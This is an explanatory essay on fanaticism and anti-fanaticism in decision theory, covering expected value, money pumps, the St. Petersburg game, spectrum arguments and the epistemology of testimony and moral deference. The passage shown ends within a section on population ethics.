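# Anti-Fanaticism and the Case Against Handing Over One's Moral Judgement

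## Expected value and relying on another person's word

In decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, fanaticism is the thesis that a chance, however tiny, of a large enough good is better than any sure good. Anti-fanaticism is the opposing thesis that a small enough chance carries only limited weight, whatever is at stake. The debate grew out of practical questions, such as how much a government should spend on deflecting an asteroid that will almost certainly never come. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) examines the arguments on both sides and defends a view between them.

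A separate debate in moral philosophy and the theory of knowledge is about whether anything is wrong with moral deference, which means taking a moral view from someone else without seeing the reasons for it. People defer in this way to friends, priests, parents and experts.

The debates about fanaticism and moral deference are related because both concern what may overrule a person's own considered moral judgement. If fanaticism is true, an expected value calculation may do so. Someone who feels sure that she ought to save a hundred people can find that a gamble which will probably save nobody has a higher expected value, and she then has to decide whether to correct her judgement or distrust the calculation. When people defer, they let someone else overrule their judgement, who may or may not know better. A person can face both pressures at once, as when a stranger promises astronomical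 results in return for a modest sacrifice and offers only their word as evidence.

### Probability and expected value

Decision theorists call an option with an uncertain result a prospect, and they describe it by its possible outcomes and the probability of each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains that probability here usually means degree of belief, or "credence". A credence is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person believes that something will happen. The encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a dangerous summit. She may have good weather records for the region, but she still has to judge how far they apply to this mountain today, and she bases her decision on the probability she arrives at. Her choices can partly reveal her credences. If she can stake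 the same prize on a coin landing heads or tails and prefers heads, she presumably thinks heads more likely.

To find the expected value of a prospect, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose a health ministry has money for one of two programmes. The safe option will save 100 lives for certain. The long shot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every life counts equally, so that saving two people is twice as good as saving one, the safe option has an expected value of 100 lives and the long shot has an expected value of 1/1,000 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 lives. On this measure the long shot is ten times as good, although in 999 cases out of 1,000 it fails and the 100 people whom the safe option would have saved die.

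The long shot's expected value of 1,000 people saved is an average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The word "expected" can mislead, because nobody who picks the long shot should expect to save 1,000 people, which is not a possible result. One old defence of ranking options by expected value is that people who rank them this way do better in the long run. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that defence has lost favour. It is especially weak for long shots, because the ministry would have to take this gamble nearly 700 times before it was more likely than not to have succeeded at least once.

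### Expected utility and caution about risk

Expected utility is the same kind of sum, with utilities in place of values. A utility is a number that represents how an outcome figures in a person's preferences, and it may rise more slowly than the value of the outcome does. Tarsney illustrates the difference with someone who ranks prospects by the expected square root of the number of lives saved. Applied to the ministry's two programmes, her rule reverses the order:

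| | 100 lives for sure | 1 in 1,000 chance of a million lives |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 100 | 1/1,000 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 |
| Expected square root of lives saved | √100 = 10 | 1/1,000 × √1,000,000 = 1 |

She values the long shot exactly as much as saving one person for certain, so she would rather save two people for sure than take it. She may still think that each life adds the same value, so that saving a million people is ten thousand times as good as saving a hundred, and yet be unwilling to stake the hundred on so slim a chance. She is risk-averse, meaning that she prefers a sure good to a gamble with the same expected value, and often to a gamble with a higher one.

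But she too takes the 1 in 1,000 chance once the prize exceeds 100 million lives, whereas someone who goes by expected value takes it once the prize exceeds 100,000. The square root raises the prize needed to outweigh the sure thing, but some prize is always large enough, because the square root grows without limit. Within expected utility theory, only a utility function with an upper bound would limit what a chance can be worth no matter how many lives are on offer.

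Utilities may look like arbitrary numbers, a worry that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern addressed in 1944. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can measure her utility for Bangkok by offering her either a holiday there or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjusting the odds until she doesn't mind which she gets. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences among lotteries meet four conditions will choose as if she were maximising expected utility. She must be able to compare any two lotteries, and her comparisons must be transitive (explained below). The other two conditions are called continuity and independence.

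Continuity requires that if one outcome is worse than what a person has and another is better, some gamble between the two is exactly as good as what she has. Many people object that they would not accept any risk of death for $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which carries a very small risk of death.

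Independence requires that any part two lotteries share make no difference to which of them she prefers. The French economist Maurice Allais found a case in the 1950s where many people break this rule. In a version with a hundred numbered tickets, one lottery pays $2,400 whichever ticket comes up. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. But if tickets 35 to 100 are changed to pay nothing in both lotteries, many of the same people prefer the one with the $2,500 prize. No utility function produces both preferences, because the change was the same in both lotteries. People seem to value certainty itself, so the slight extra risk of getting nothing matters more to them when they could have been sure of something. Expected utility theory can account for the square-root ranker's caution but not for this preference for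 certainty. Even so, it remains the prevailing theory of rational choice, and whether Allais's subjects were irrational is still in dispute.

### Transitivity, money pumps and dominance

Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefer A to C. For example, someone who would rather save 300 people than 200, and 200 than 100, should rather save 300 than 100. The philosopher Larry Temkin has denied that transitivity always holds. A car buyer might compare one pair of cars mainly by speed, another pair by safety and a third pair by looks, and so prefer the first car to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. John Broome answers that the desirability of a fully described car does not depend on which car it is compared with.

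Another defence of transitivity uses a money pump, a series of choices that each fit a person's preferences but together leave her worse off than another series she could have chosen. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, which pays a lot more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it brings more prestige for only a little less money. But she prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship for the same reason. The dean knows her preferences and charges her $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, she has the contract she started with and has lost $60.

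Philosophers use this story to argue that the preferences themselves are irrational, because in some possible situation they would lead an otherwise sensible person to pay for what she could have kept for free. The argument works only if she knows in advance what offers are coming, since losing money to someone better informed is not a sign of irrationality. But the simple version fails under that condition. If she knows that there will be three offers, she can see that taking the associate post will end with her paying to get back to where she began, so she takes the assistant post and stops.

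Gustafsson repairs the argument by changing the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to close the matter and leave her with the full professorship. If she refuses, he offers to exchange the professorship for the associate post, and if she refuses that too, for the assistant post. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would accept the last offer and become an assistant. The second offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and she would choose associate. So the opening offer is a choice between a full professorship less $20 and an associate post, and she pays. If she had refused all three offers, she would have kept both the professorship and the $20. She pays because she looks ahead, so foresight can hardly save her from paying. A critic can still reply that she should resolve at the start to refuse every offer and then keep to that plan, but Gustafsson rejects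 this reply too.

Stochastic dominance requires preferring a prospect that dominates another. One prospect dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a chapter on the *utilitarianism.net* website, gives an easy case. Prospect A has a 50% chance of saving one life and a 50% chance of saving three. Prospect B has a 50% chance of saving one and a 50% chance of saving two. Both are certain to save at least one person and equally likely to save at least two, but only A could save three, so A dominates. Dominance compares chances before the outcomes are known, so A could still turn out worse. If separate coin tosses decide the results, A might save one person where B would have saved two.

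Almost everyone accepts this principle, partly because it requires so little. It doesn't apply to the ministry's choice because neither option dominates the other. The safe option is more likely to save at least one life, or at least a hundred, but the long shot is more likely to save at least a hundred and one. The choice therefore has to depend on a person's attitude to risk.

### Testimony

Most of the facts used in such calculations come from other people. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for any statement that one person makes and another takes on trust, whether or not it is made in court. The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in 1748 that no species of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony. John Hardwig opened *Epistemic dependence* (1985) with a list of things he believed without having the evidence for them,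 including that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor, and that his irregular heartbeat was of a particular medical kind. He called the list virtually endless. Anyone who believed only what she had checked would have to give up her own date of birth and nearly all of history, medicine and geography.

Relying on others for facts is normal and usually wise. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, reports that most philosophers consider testimony an important source of knowledge and argue mainly about how and when it works. Reductionists, whose view is traced to Hume, think a listener needs positive reasons of her own to believe the speaker is reliable. She has such reasons if a friend with a long record of accurate sports reports tells her that the home team won last night. Their opponents, whose view goes back to Thomas Reid, think a listener is entitled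 to believe what people say unless something counts against it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* collects awkward cases for each side. Small children learn from their parents long before they can check whether their parents are reliable. A traveller in a strange city can ask a passer-by the way to her hotel and reasonably believe the answer, knowing next to nothing about the person. These cases favour Reid. But his view would also entitle a listener with no grounds for doubt to believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, which looks gullible. Perhaps the evidence a listener should demand depends on the claim. Most passers-by know the way to a hotel and few have a motive to lie about it, but strangers also make claims that they know little about or have a motive to lie about. Hume advised proportioning belief to the evidence. A hundred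 observations on one side and fifty on the other, he thought, should leave a person doubtful, while a hundred against one should leave her fairly sure.

A layperson often cannot assess an expert's reasons at all, which raises the further question of how to weigh the expert's word. Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's word should replace the listener's other reasons on the point, not just be added to them. Jennifer Lackey objects that a man who trusts his otherwise reliable pastor would then be justified in believing the pastor's claim that women are inherently inferior to men. Lackey treats even an expert's word as one strong reason among others, so the listener keeps whatever reasons she had. The objection is good when the listener has solid grounds of her own, but it has less force when the question is the dose of a drug, because a patient's hunches are worth little compared with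 a pharmacist's training.

In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén traces to the Enlightenment the ideal that people should not rely on anyone's say-so when they can evaluate the evidence for themselves. Much recent work rejects this ideal as too focused on isolated individuals. Dellsén would keep it for experts, which leaves everyone else free to rely on what others tell them. In *Moral Testimony*, Curtis observes that people ask one another about the weather, the quickest way downtown without a car, and whether a restaurant serves noodles. Hardly anyone doubts that a friend's word is reason enough to believe that the taco truck is open, but it is much less clear whether it could be reason enough to believe that eating the carne asada is wrong.

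## What fanaticism and anti-fanaticism claim, and why fanaticism looks wrong

Most people sometimes make sacrifices that will probably prove pointless. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, describes Kayla, who has a slight cough. It is very likely her seasonal allergies but might be COVID-19, so she skips her mother's birthday party to protect her grandfather, who will be there. Her mother will be badly disappointed, probably for nothing. Kayla still seems to be right, because giving her grandfather a deadly disease would be so much worse than missing a party.

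Fanaticism extends this kind of reasoning to every probability above zero. A fanatic thinks that even if the risk were one in a trillion, or a trillion times smaller again, some harm would be so terrible that Kayla ought to make a sacrifice to avoid it. Fanatics think the same about gains.

### The two theses

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines the thesis for gains as follows. For any finite value v, however large, and any probability p above zero, however small, there is some finite value V such that a prospect with probability p of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for sure.

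V comes last in this definition, so it can depend on both v and p. A fanatic need not think that one particular prize justifies every gamble, and she may demand a bigger prize if the chance of winning shrinks. But she can never reject a gamble because the chance is too small for any prize to compensate.

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) states fanaticism as a requirement of rationality and allows the losing outcome of the gamble to be anything worse than the safe option, even something dreadful. Tarsney adds a negative version about losses and pairs each version with an anti-fanatical thesis that requires the opposite.

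| | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Fanaticism | However good the sure outcome and however small the chance, there is some prize for which a rational person must prefer the gamble. | However bad the sure outcome and however small the risk, there is some disaster for which a rational person must accept the bad outcome to avoid the risk. |
| Anti-fanaticism | For some sure outcome and some small chance, a rational person must prefer the sure outcome, however good the prize. | For some bad outcome and some small risk, a rational person must run the risk and not accept the bad outcome, however terrible the disaster. |

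Fanaticism is a claim about every sure outcome and every probability, while anti-fanaticism requires only one case in which no prize is large enough to justify the gamble. So an anti-fanatic can take many long shots. She must have a limit somewhere, but anti-fanatics can disagree about where it is.

Someone could also be fanatical about losses but not about gains. Many people find it less strange to sacrifice a lot to avoid a tiny risk of catastrophe than to do so for a tiny chance of paradise. But the two kinds of fanaticism usually go together. If the prize that justifies the gamble is a vast number of happy lives, there is a matching disaster with a vast number of miserable ones.

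Fanaticism and anti-fanaticism can't both be true, but both can be false, because rationality might neither require fanatical preferences nor forbid them, a view called permissivism. So an argument against fanaticism doesn't establish anti-fanaticism without a further premise.

A fanatic in decision theory can be mild, open-minded and almost certain that what she is working for will never happen, whereas a fanatic in the everyday sense is so devoted to a cause that she won't listen to anyone, and is usually sure that she is right. Wilkinson traces the decision-theory use of the word to the philosophers Nick Bostrom, in 2011, and Nicholas Beckstead, in 2013. Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same thesis "recklessness" in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023).

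### A thousand lives or a chance of 10²⁷

Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, imagines a donor who can give a large sum to one of two organisations. An anti-malaria charity would certainly save a thousand lives. The other organisation would research a mythical substance that might solve all of humanity's problems. The chance of success is one in a billion billion, or 10⁻¹⁸, and success would produce a billion billion billion happy lives, or 10²⁷. The donor cares only about the number of happy lives and counts each one equally. For her the expected value of the research is

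10⁻¹⁸ × 10²⁷ = 10⁹

or a billion lives, a million times the expected value of the charity. But the research will almost certainly achieve nothing. A person who had taken this gamble once a second since the Big Bang would probably still be waiting for her first success, and each attempt would have cost a thousand lives.

Someone can choose the charity and still be a fanatic. The person who ranks prospects by expected square roots would choose it, but she would switch to the research if the prize rose above 10³⁹ lives.

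Bostrom has applied the same arithmetic to existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. In a 2013 paper he estimated that such a catastrophe would mean the loss of more than 10¹⁶ lives, even if nobody ever settles space or runs minds on computers. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would be far too small a change for anyone to notice, but it would save at least 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ (a hundred million) lives in expectation.

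Bostrom's larger estimate was 10⁵² lives, most of them digital, in a civilisation spread among the stars. He gave this figure only a 1% chance of being right, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives. He then valued cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. But 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ is 10³⁰, so his published figure is ten billion times too low. A reader noticed the discrepancy in an online forum thread, *help me understand this expected value calculation*, and another confirmed it. Such a slip is easy to miss, which suggests that people have a poor grasp of numbers this large.

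In Bostrom's examples, the tiny number is the change in a risk that may be large, whereas Barrett's donor has only a tiny chance of achieving anything. The multiplication is the same in both cases, and Tarsney expects people who recoil from one-in-a-googol gambles to recoil from Bostrom's reasoning too.

Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates of this kind are inflated. They depend on how much risk remains after the present danger has passed. If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction in every century, it would last only about four more centuries on average. With ten billion lives in each, Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ cut in risk would be worth about 400 lives rather than a hundred million. That matters a great deal to someone deciding where to send money, but it doesn't count against fanaticism, because a fanatic claims only that some prize would be large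 enough, not that the actual future is.

### From expected value to fanaticism

Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks value has no upper limit must be a fanatic. If value has no upper limit, then for any sure value v and probability p there is a prize V larger than v/p. The expected value of the gamble is p × V, which is more than v. For Barrett's donor, v/p is 1,000 ÷ 10⁻¹⁸ = 10²¹ lives, so the prize of 10²⁷ lives is a million times that threshold.

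Russell points out that fanaticism combines an idea about how good things can be with an idea about how to weigh risks, so an opponent can reject either one. Some people may want to deny that value is unlimited, perhaps because the millionth year of a happy life adds less than the first. This is harder to say about separate people, because the last person saved has as much to lose as the first, and harder still about suffering. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical that additional years of bad life become less bad as they accumulate. Replacing total happiness with some other measure doesn't help much either. Wilkinson notes that even people who care about the average quality of lives can face fanatical gambles, since a single blissful life that lasts long enough can raise an average as high as you like.

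Tarsney's argument about a person's own life makes the idea about risk look almost as innocent. Two extra happy years are twice as good as one, and three are three times as good. A given chance of N extra years is therefore N times as good as the same chance of one extra year, and worth N times the price. However small the chance, one extra year at those odds is surely worth some fraction of a penny. So for a large enough N, the chance is worth any finite price, including everything the person owns. The step about price is open to question, because a cautious person might agree that N years are N times as good as one and still refuse to pay N times as much for a slim chance of them.

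Expected utility theory permits this refusal, so it doesn't by itself lead to fanaticism. Suppose someone's utility for saving n lives is n/(n + 1,000,000,000). More lives always have more utility, but her utility never reaches 1. Saving a thousand lives for sure has a utility of about 10⁻⁶. A gamble with a 10⁻¹⁸ probability of success can't have an expected utility above 10⁻¹⁸, whatever the prize, so she will never take Barrett's long shot.

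### How much the intuition is worth

Many people think fanaticism is obviously false. In Tarsney's example, humanity can either have a very good future for certain, with hundreds of millions of years of prosperity, justice and happiness, or gamble on a still better one. The gamble has a one-in-a-googol (10⁻¹⁰⁰) chance of success and otherwise ends in instant annihilation. Picking one particular atom at random from the observable universe would be far more likely than winning. Yet fanaticism implies that rationality would require humanity to take the gamble if the better future were good enough.

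Wilkinson shares the intuition against fanaticism but argues that it deserves little weight, because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In a third, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. People seem to round small probabilities down to zero, even ones as large as 1%. If the same habit produces the intuition against fanaticism, the intuition is mistaken.

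This evidence is weaker than it seems. The subjects ignored a risk of 1%, and nearly everyone agrees on reflection that they should have considered it. An anti-fanatic can agree and still ignore only probabilities below, say, one in a trillion. People also err in the other direction, as Wilkinson acknowledges, by overestimating the chance of vivid events that come easily to mind. Barrett reports that the conviction grows stronger with reflection, whereas a simple bias should weaken once someone has pointed it out.

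A better reason to distrust the intuition is that nobody can picture a prize of 10²⁷ lives, let alone tell it apart from one of 10³⁹. The feeling that no number of lives could be enough may only reflect a failure to grasp the numbers. Beckstead and Thomas add that in a real case with such stakes, people would sensibly suspect a trick or wonder whether they were hallucinating, and that these suspicions may affect their reaction to an imaginary case that rules them out. Discarding the intuition on these grounds would be odd, but the intuition can't settle the matter alone.

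Another argument, from Bradley Monton, is that people live only once and make too few choices for their gains and losses to average out, so someone who cares how her life actually goes has no reason to accept long shots. Wilkinson finds this plausible for a person's private interests but not for morality, because the state of the world depends on the choices of very many people. If they all maximise expected value, some of their long shots should succeed.

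That reply works for moderately long shots but doesn't help much with Barrett's. If all eight billion people alive took that gamble once a day, they would wait about 340,000 years on average for a single success. Wilkinson suggests that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers, in which case the average result would match the gamble's expected value. But then the case for sacrificing a thousand lives would depend on what people do in galaxies we can't reach.

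### The St. Petersburg game

Fanaticism also leads to trouble that doesn't depend on anyone's gut reaction. The trouble goes back to a game that the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli described in a letter of 1713. His cousin Daniel Bernoulli published an analysis of it in St Petersburg in 1738, which gave the game its name. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. She wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on, with the prize doubling each time. Her expected winnings are

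(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

and this sum grows past every finite number. A player who cared only about expected winnings would hand over all her savings for one turn, although half the time she would get $2 back.

Daniel Bernoulli answered, correctly, that money matters less to people the more of it they have, which explains why nobody sensible pays a fortune to play. But Barrett restates the game with happy lives in place of dollars, and Bernoulli's answer doesn't work for someone who counts every life equally. Such a person must prefer playing to saving a thousand lives for certain, or even a billion, though she has only a 1 in 512 chance of getting more than a thousand. Using utilities that rise more slowly than the number of lives doesn't help either. The economist Karl Menger showed in 1934 that as long as utility has no upper limit, someone can design a game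 with faster-growing prizes that recreates the problem.

Beckstead and Thomas show that fanaticism and some very modest assumptions are enough to build a game of this kind, without relying on expected values or utilities. The construction starts with saving one life for sure. A fanatic must think that a 1/2 chance of some first prize is better than that, that a 1/4 chance of some second prize is better than the first for sure, that a 1/8 chance of some third prize is better than the second for sure, and so on for ever. For someone who goes by expected lives, the prizes could be 3, 13, 105, 1,681 and 53,793 lives, and so on. A more cautious fanatic would need larger numbers, but fanaticism guarantees that large enough numbers exist.

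Now suppose a coin is tossed until it lands tails. She saves 3 lives if that happens on the first toss, 13 if on the second, 105 if on the third, 1,681 if on the fourth, and so on. A 1/16 chance of saving 1,681 lives, and otherwise nobody, is better than saving 105 for sure. The game includes that same chance and also saves people on every other result, so by stochastic dominance it is better still. By transitivity, the game is better than saving 105 lives for sure. The same reasoning shows that the game is better than getting any one of its prizes for sure, because there is always a next prize.

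The fanatic must therefore prefer playing the game to each of its possible results. Suppose she has just played and saved 1,681 lives. She would give up that result to play again, even though she would then have a 7 in 8 chance of saving 105 people or fewer. She could have known before the first toss that she would want to exchange any result for another turn.

Suppose also that two separate coins decide two games with the same prizes. Whatever the second game yields, the fanatic would swap the result for a turn at the first. The first game can't be better than the second, because they offer exactly the same chances of the same prizes. But it would have to be better if one prospect is better than another whenever it is better than everything the other could lead to. So the fanatic has to give up either that extremely natural principle or a principle used in the proof.

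### A money pump for fanatics

Tarsney uses games of this kind to build a money pump against fanatics. It involves three tickets and two coins, one blue and one green. Someone tosses each coin until it lands tails. The prizes below, in lives saved, come from the game just described, but the argument works with any series of prizes that has the same structure.

| First tails on toss | Probability | Green | Low Blue | High Blue |
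|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 13 | 105 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 13 | 105 | 1,681 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 105 | 1,681 | 53,793 |
| … | … | … | … | … |

The fanatic first chooses between Low Blue and High Blue, which both depend on the blue coin. High Blue saves more people, whichever toss gives the first tails. But if she picks High Blue, she will see how the blue coin lands and then, before the green coin is tossed, be offered the Green ticket in exchange for her result. She gets no such offer with Low Blue.

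She reasons backwards, as the academic did with the dean's three contracts. Suppose she takes High Blue and wins 1,681 lives. She will swap them for the Green ticket, because she prefers it to getting any prize in the series for sure. She will do the same if she wins 105 lives, or 53,793, or any other number, so if she picks High Blue she will end up with Green.

Her real choice at the start is between Low Blue and Green. Low Blue gives her the same odds as Green with a bigger prize at every step, so she takes Low Blue. If tails comes up on the first toss, she saves 13 people. If she had picked High Blue and kept it, she would have saved 105. She knew before the first toss that, whenever tails first came up, she would save fewer people than she could have.

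She reasoned correctly, and nobody deceived her or kept information from her. At each point she did what her preferences favoured, and she correctly predicted her own later behaviour. Tarsney concludes that her preferences are at fault. But the argument relies on transitivity, stochastic dominance and assumptions about how a rational person plans ahead, so a fanatic can try to avoid the conclusion by rejecting any of these.

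One way out is resolute choice, which means choosing the best plan at the start and sticking to it. A resolute fanatic takes High Blue and ignores the offer of Green. This has some appeal because it is certain to save more people than Low Blue would have. But she has to refuse the Green ticket when she considers it the better option. Tarsney thinks it is easy to see why people should keep to a plan when weakness of will tempts them to abandon it. It is much harder to see why an earlier decision should overrule a preference that she formed rationally and still holds. She would also be refusing a gamble for a sure thing, which is not what one expects of a fanatic.

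Tarsney thinks a better defence is to admit that rational people sometimes make choices that are certain to turn out worse than an available alternative. The pump needs an unlimited series of prizes. If the tossing had to stop after a hundred rounds, there would be a top prize, and anyone who won it would keep it. Perhaps we shouldn't expect rational preferences to work smoothly when there are infinitely many possible results. People discussing the Effective Altruism Forum post *Why I'm a fanatic* considered a similar idea, that when a view has strange implications because of strange mathematics, the problem lies with the mathematics.

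One commenter there replied that the usual arguments for rules about finite gambles support the same rules for infinite ones. A fanatic who makes an exception for infinite cases therefore weakens the arguments that made her a fanatic. This seems right, but it doesn't refute her, since many principles that hold for finite collections fail for infinite ones. She would be less convincing if she said that such games could never exist because nobody could pay out the prizes. She already believes that there is a large enough prize for every probability, however small, so she can't easily object that the prizes have no upper limit. She would have to argue that no single gamble could contain them all.

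### Any chance of infinite value

A single infinite prize causes trouble even without an unlimited series of finite ones. Wilkinson describes a donor with $2,000 who can either pay for bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the very distant future. The universe probably doesn't have the right structure, but if it does, positronium might one day run infinitely many blissful minds, and her $2,000 has a tiny chance of making the difference. The expected value of funding the research is infinite at any probability above zero, so it would remain the better choice even if the bednets could save a billion people.

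Beckstead and Thomas show that fanaticism has consequences for infinite values even if it is defined only for finite ones, as Wilkinson defines it. Suppose the alternatives are a finite good for sure and a tiny chance of an infinite good. By fanaticism, there is some finite prize for which the tiny chance is better than the sure good. An infinite prize is better than that finite one, so the same chance of the infinite prize is at least as good. By transitivity, the chance of the infinite good is better than the sure finite good, whatever the sure good is and however small the chance. Blaise Pascal reasoned similarly in the seventeenth century, when he argued that any chance of eternal life outweighs everything a person could gain on earth.

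The fanatic could avoid this conclusion if she were completely certain that infinite value is impossible, or that nothing she does could affect it. Near-certainty isn't enough, and Barrett doubts that anyone can be completely certain. Beckstead and Thomas think that current knowledge of cosmology leaves the possibility open. With one slightly stronger assumption, they also show that she must prefer a higher chance of an infinite good to a lower one, whatever finite goods come with the lower one, so she would give up any number of lives to raise the chance by a trillionth of a trillionth.

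The fanatic may hope that the chances cancel out, but they would have to balance exactly, since the slightest difference would settle her decision. A common reply to Pascal is that for every god who might reward belief, there could be another who would punish it. Barrett finds it suspiciously convenient to suppose that such chances balance in every case. If nobody can tell which chance is greater, the fanatic is no better off, because she has no idea what to do about the only thing that matters to her decision.

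Beckstead and Thomas offer the fanatic a more hopeful answer. If people can ever bring about infinite value, they will probably need a civilisation that has survived and flourished for a very long time, so she has reason to prevent disasters and help later generations, much as other people do. Her reasons would still be peculiar, because she would give up smoking mainly to stay alive until someone discovers how to make her life infinitely good, and the misery of lung cancer would hardly matter by comparison.

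The overlap also might not last. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain, correctly, that infinite value is out of reach. They could use their resources to build an extremely good society for everyone. If they were fanatics, they would probably put nearly everything into research on infinite value instead. Each failure would make them more confident that the research was hopeless, but they would continue until they were completely certain, which might never happen.

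## Arguments that rejecting fanaticism costs more than accepting it

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism, despite the intuition against it, because the alternatives look worse. The main arguments for fanaticism all show that a few principles most people find plausible together imply it, so an anti-fanatic has to give up at least one of those principles. None of these arguments assumes that people should maximise expected value.

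### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on her deathbed. There is no afterlife, but God gives her a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. He goes on like this, each time multiplying the years by ten and lowering her chance by 0.1%.

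| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 1/2 |
| 6,905 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁵ | about 1/1,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

She makes 50,000 trades with the devil in an hour. Each one looks like an excellent deal, but together they make it almost certain that she will die that night.

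This is a spectrum, or continuum, argument. Its first premise is that a large enough increase in a good always makes up for a slight enough drop in its probability. Its second is transitivity, which means that if each ticket is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. The devil can continue until the chance is as small as he likes, so the two premises imply fanaticism. The same argument works for lives saved, and a version with years of suffering implies fanaticism about losses.

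Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory for ranking prospects must have one of three unattractive features. It can be reckless (their word for fanatical) and recommend all the trades. It can reject transitivity. Or it can be timid, which means that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability. If the dying woman stops after 693 trades, for example, she must think no lifespan is long enough to justify lowering her chance by another twentieth of a percentage point.

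If she rejected transitivity, she could say that every trade is an improvement and that the last ticket is still worse than the first. But suppose the devil laid out all 50,001 tickets and told her to pick one. Every ticket would be worse than some other, so she would have no good choice. Beckstead and Thomas accept that their argument could support rejecting transitivity, but they aren't inclined to give it up.

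Most anti-fanatics choose timidity, and Beckstead and Thomas have a further argument against it. Suppose a raffle draw has a 10% chance of triggering a mechanism that saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers a redesign that, when triggered, has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of partly failing and saving only 999. A second redesign would raise the 10,000 to 100,000 and lower the 999 to 998. Each redesign is 99 times as likely to multiply the number of people saved by ten as to reduce it by one. After a thousand redesigns, the mechanism saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people or, if it fails, nobody, and the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. If every redesign was an improvement, then by transitivity the final design is better than the original. Someone who is timid about this drop in probability therefore has to reject at least one of the redesigns.

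Wilkinson nevertheless admits that an anti-fanatic might think timidity a minor drawback. Barrett thinks the drawback is even smaller, because the argument resembles the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. In the same way, lowering a probability by 0.1% never seems to make it negligible, yet some probabilities may be negligible. If the boundary between negligible probabilities and the rest is vague, every trade will look good to the anti-fanatic when she considers it alone, and the last ticket will still look worse than the first.

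This explains the intuitions well, but it doesn't settle where the dying woman should stop, and wherever she stops, she will turn down a trade that looks as good as those she accepted. People often have to live with that kind of awkwardness. Barrett gives the example of a parent watching a child. There is surely no exact number of seconds after which looking away becomes negligent, but some lapses are clearly too long.

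Wilkinson puts more weight on an argument about scale. If one option is better than another, it should remain better when every value in both is multiplied by the same number. Take an anti-fanatic who would rather save 1,000 people than have a one-in-a-trillion chance of any prize, no matter how large. If she would give up saving one person for the same chance of some large enough prize, then multiplying all the values by 1,000 reverses her preference, although the probabilities and proportions haven't changed. She could avoid the reversal by refusing to give up any sure good, however small, for that chance. But Wilkinson shows that there would then be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than even a trivial good at the higher one.

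The reversal seems easier to accept, since many people would take a risk with one life that they wouldn't take with a thousand. Wilkinson replies that such caution makes sense for money but not for moral value, because the thousandth life counts as much as the first. But someone can accept that each life counts equally and still be more cautious when more lives are at stake.

### Lives in ancient Egypt

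Wilkinson's strongest arguments adapt an old objection from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist. Some philosophers have held that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare. Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit pointed out in the 1980s that, on this view, whether a couple should have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their lives affect the average. Most people find it absurd that the couple's decision should depend on this.

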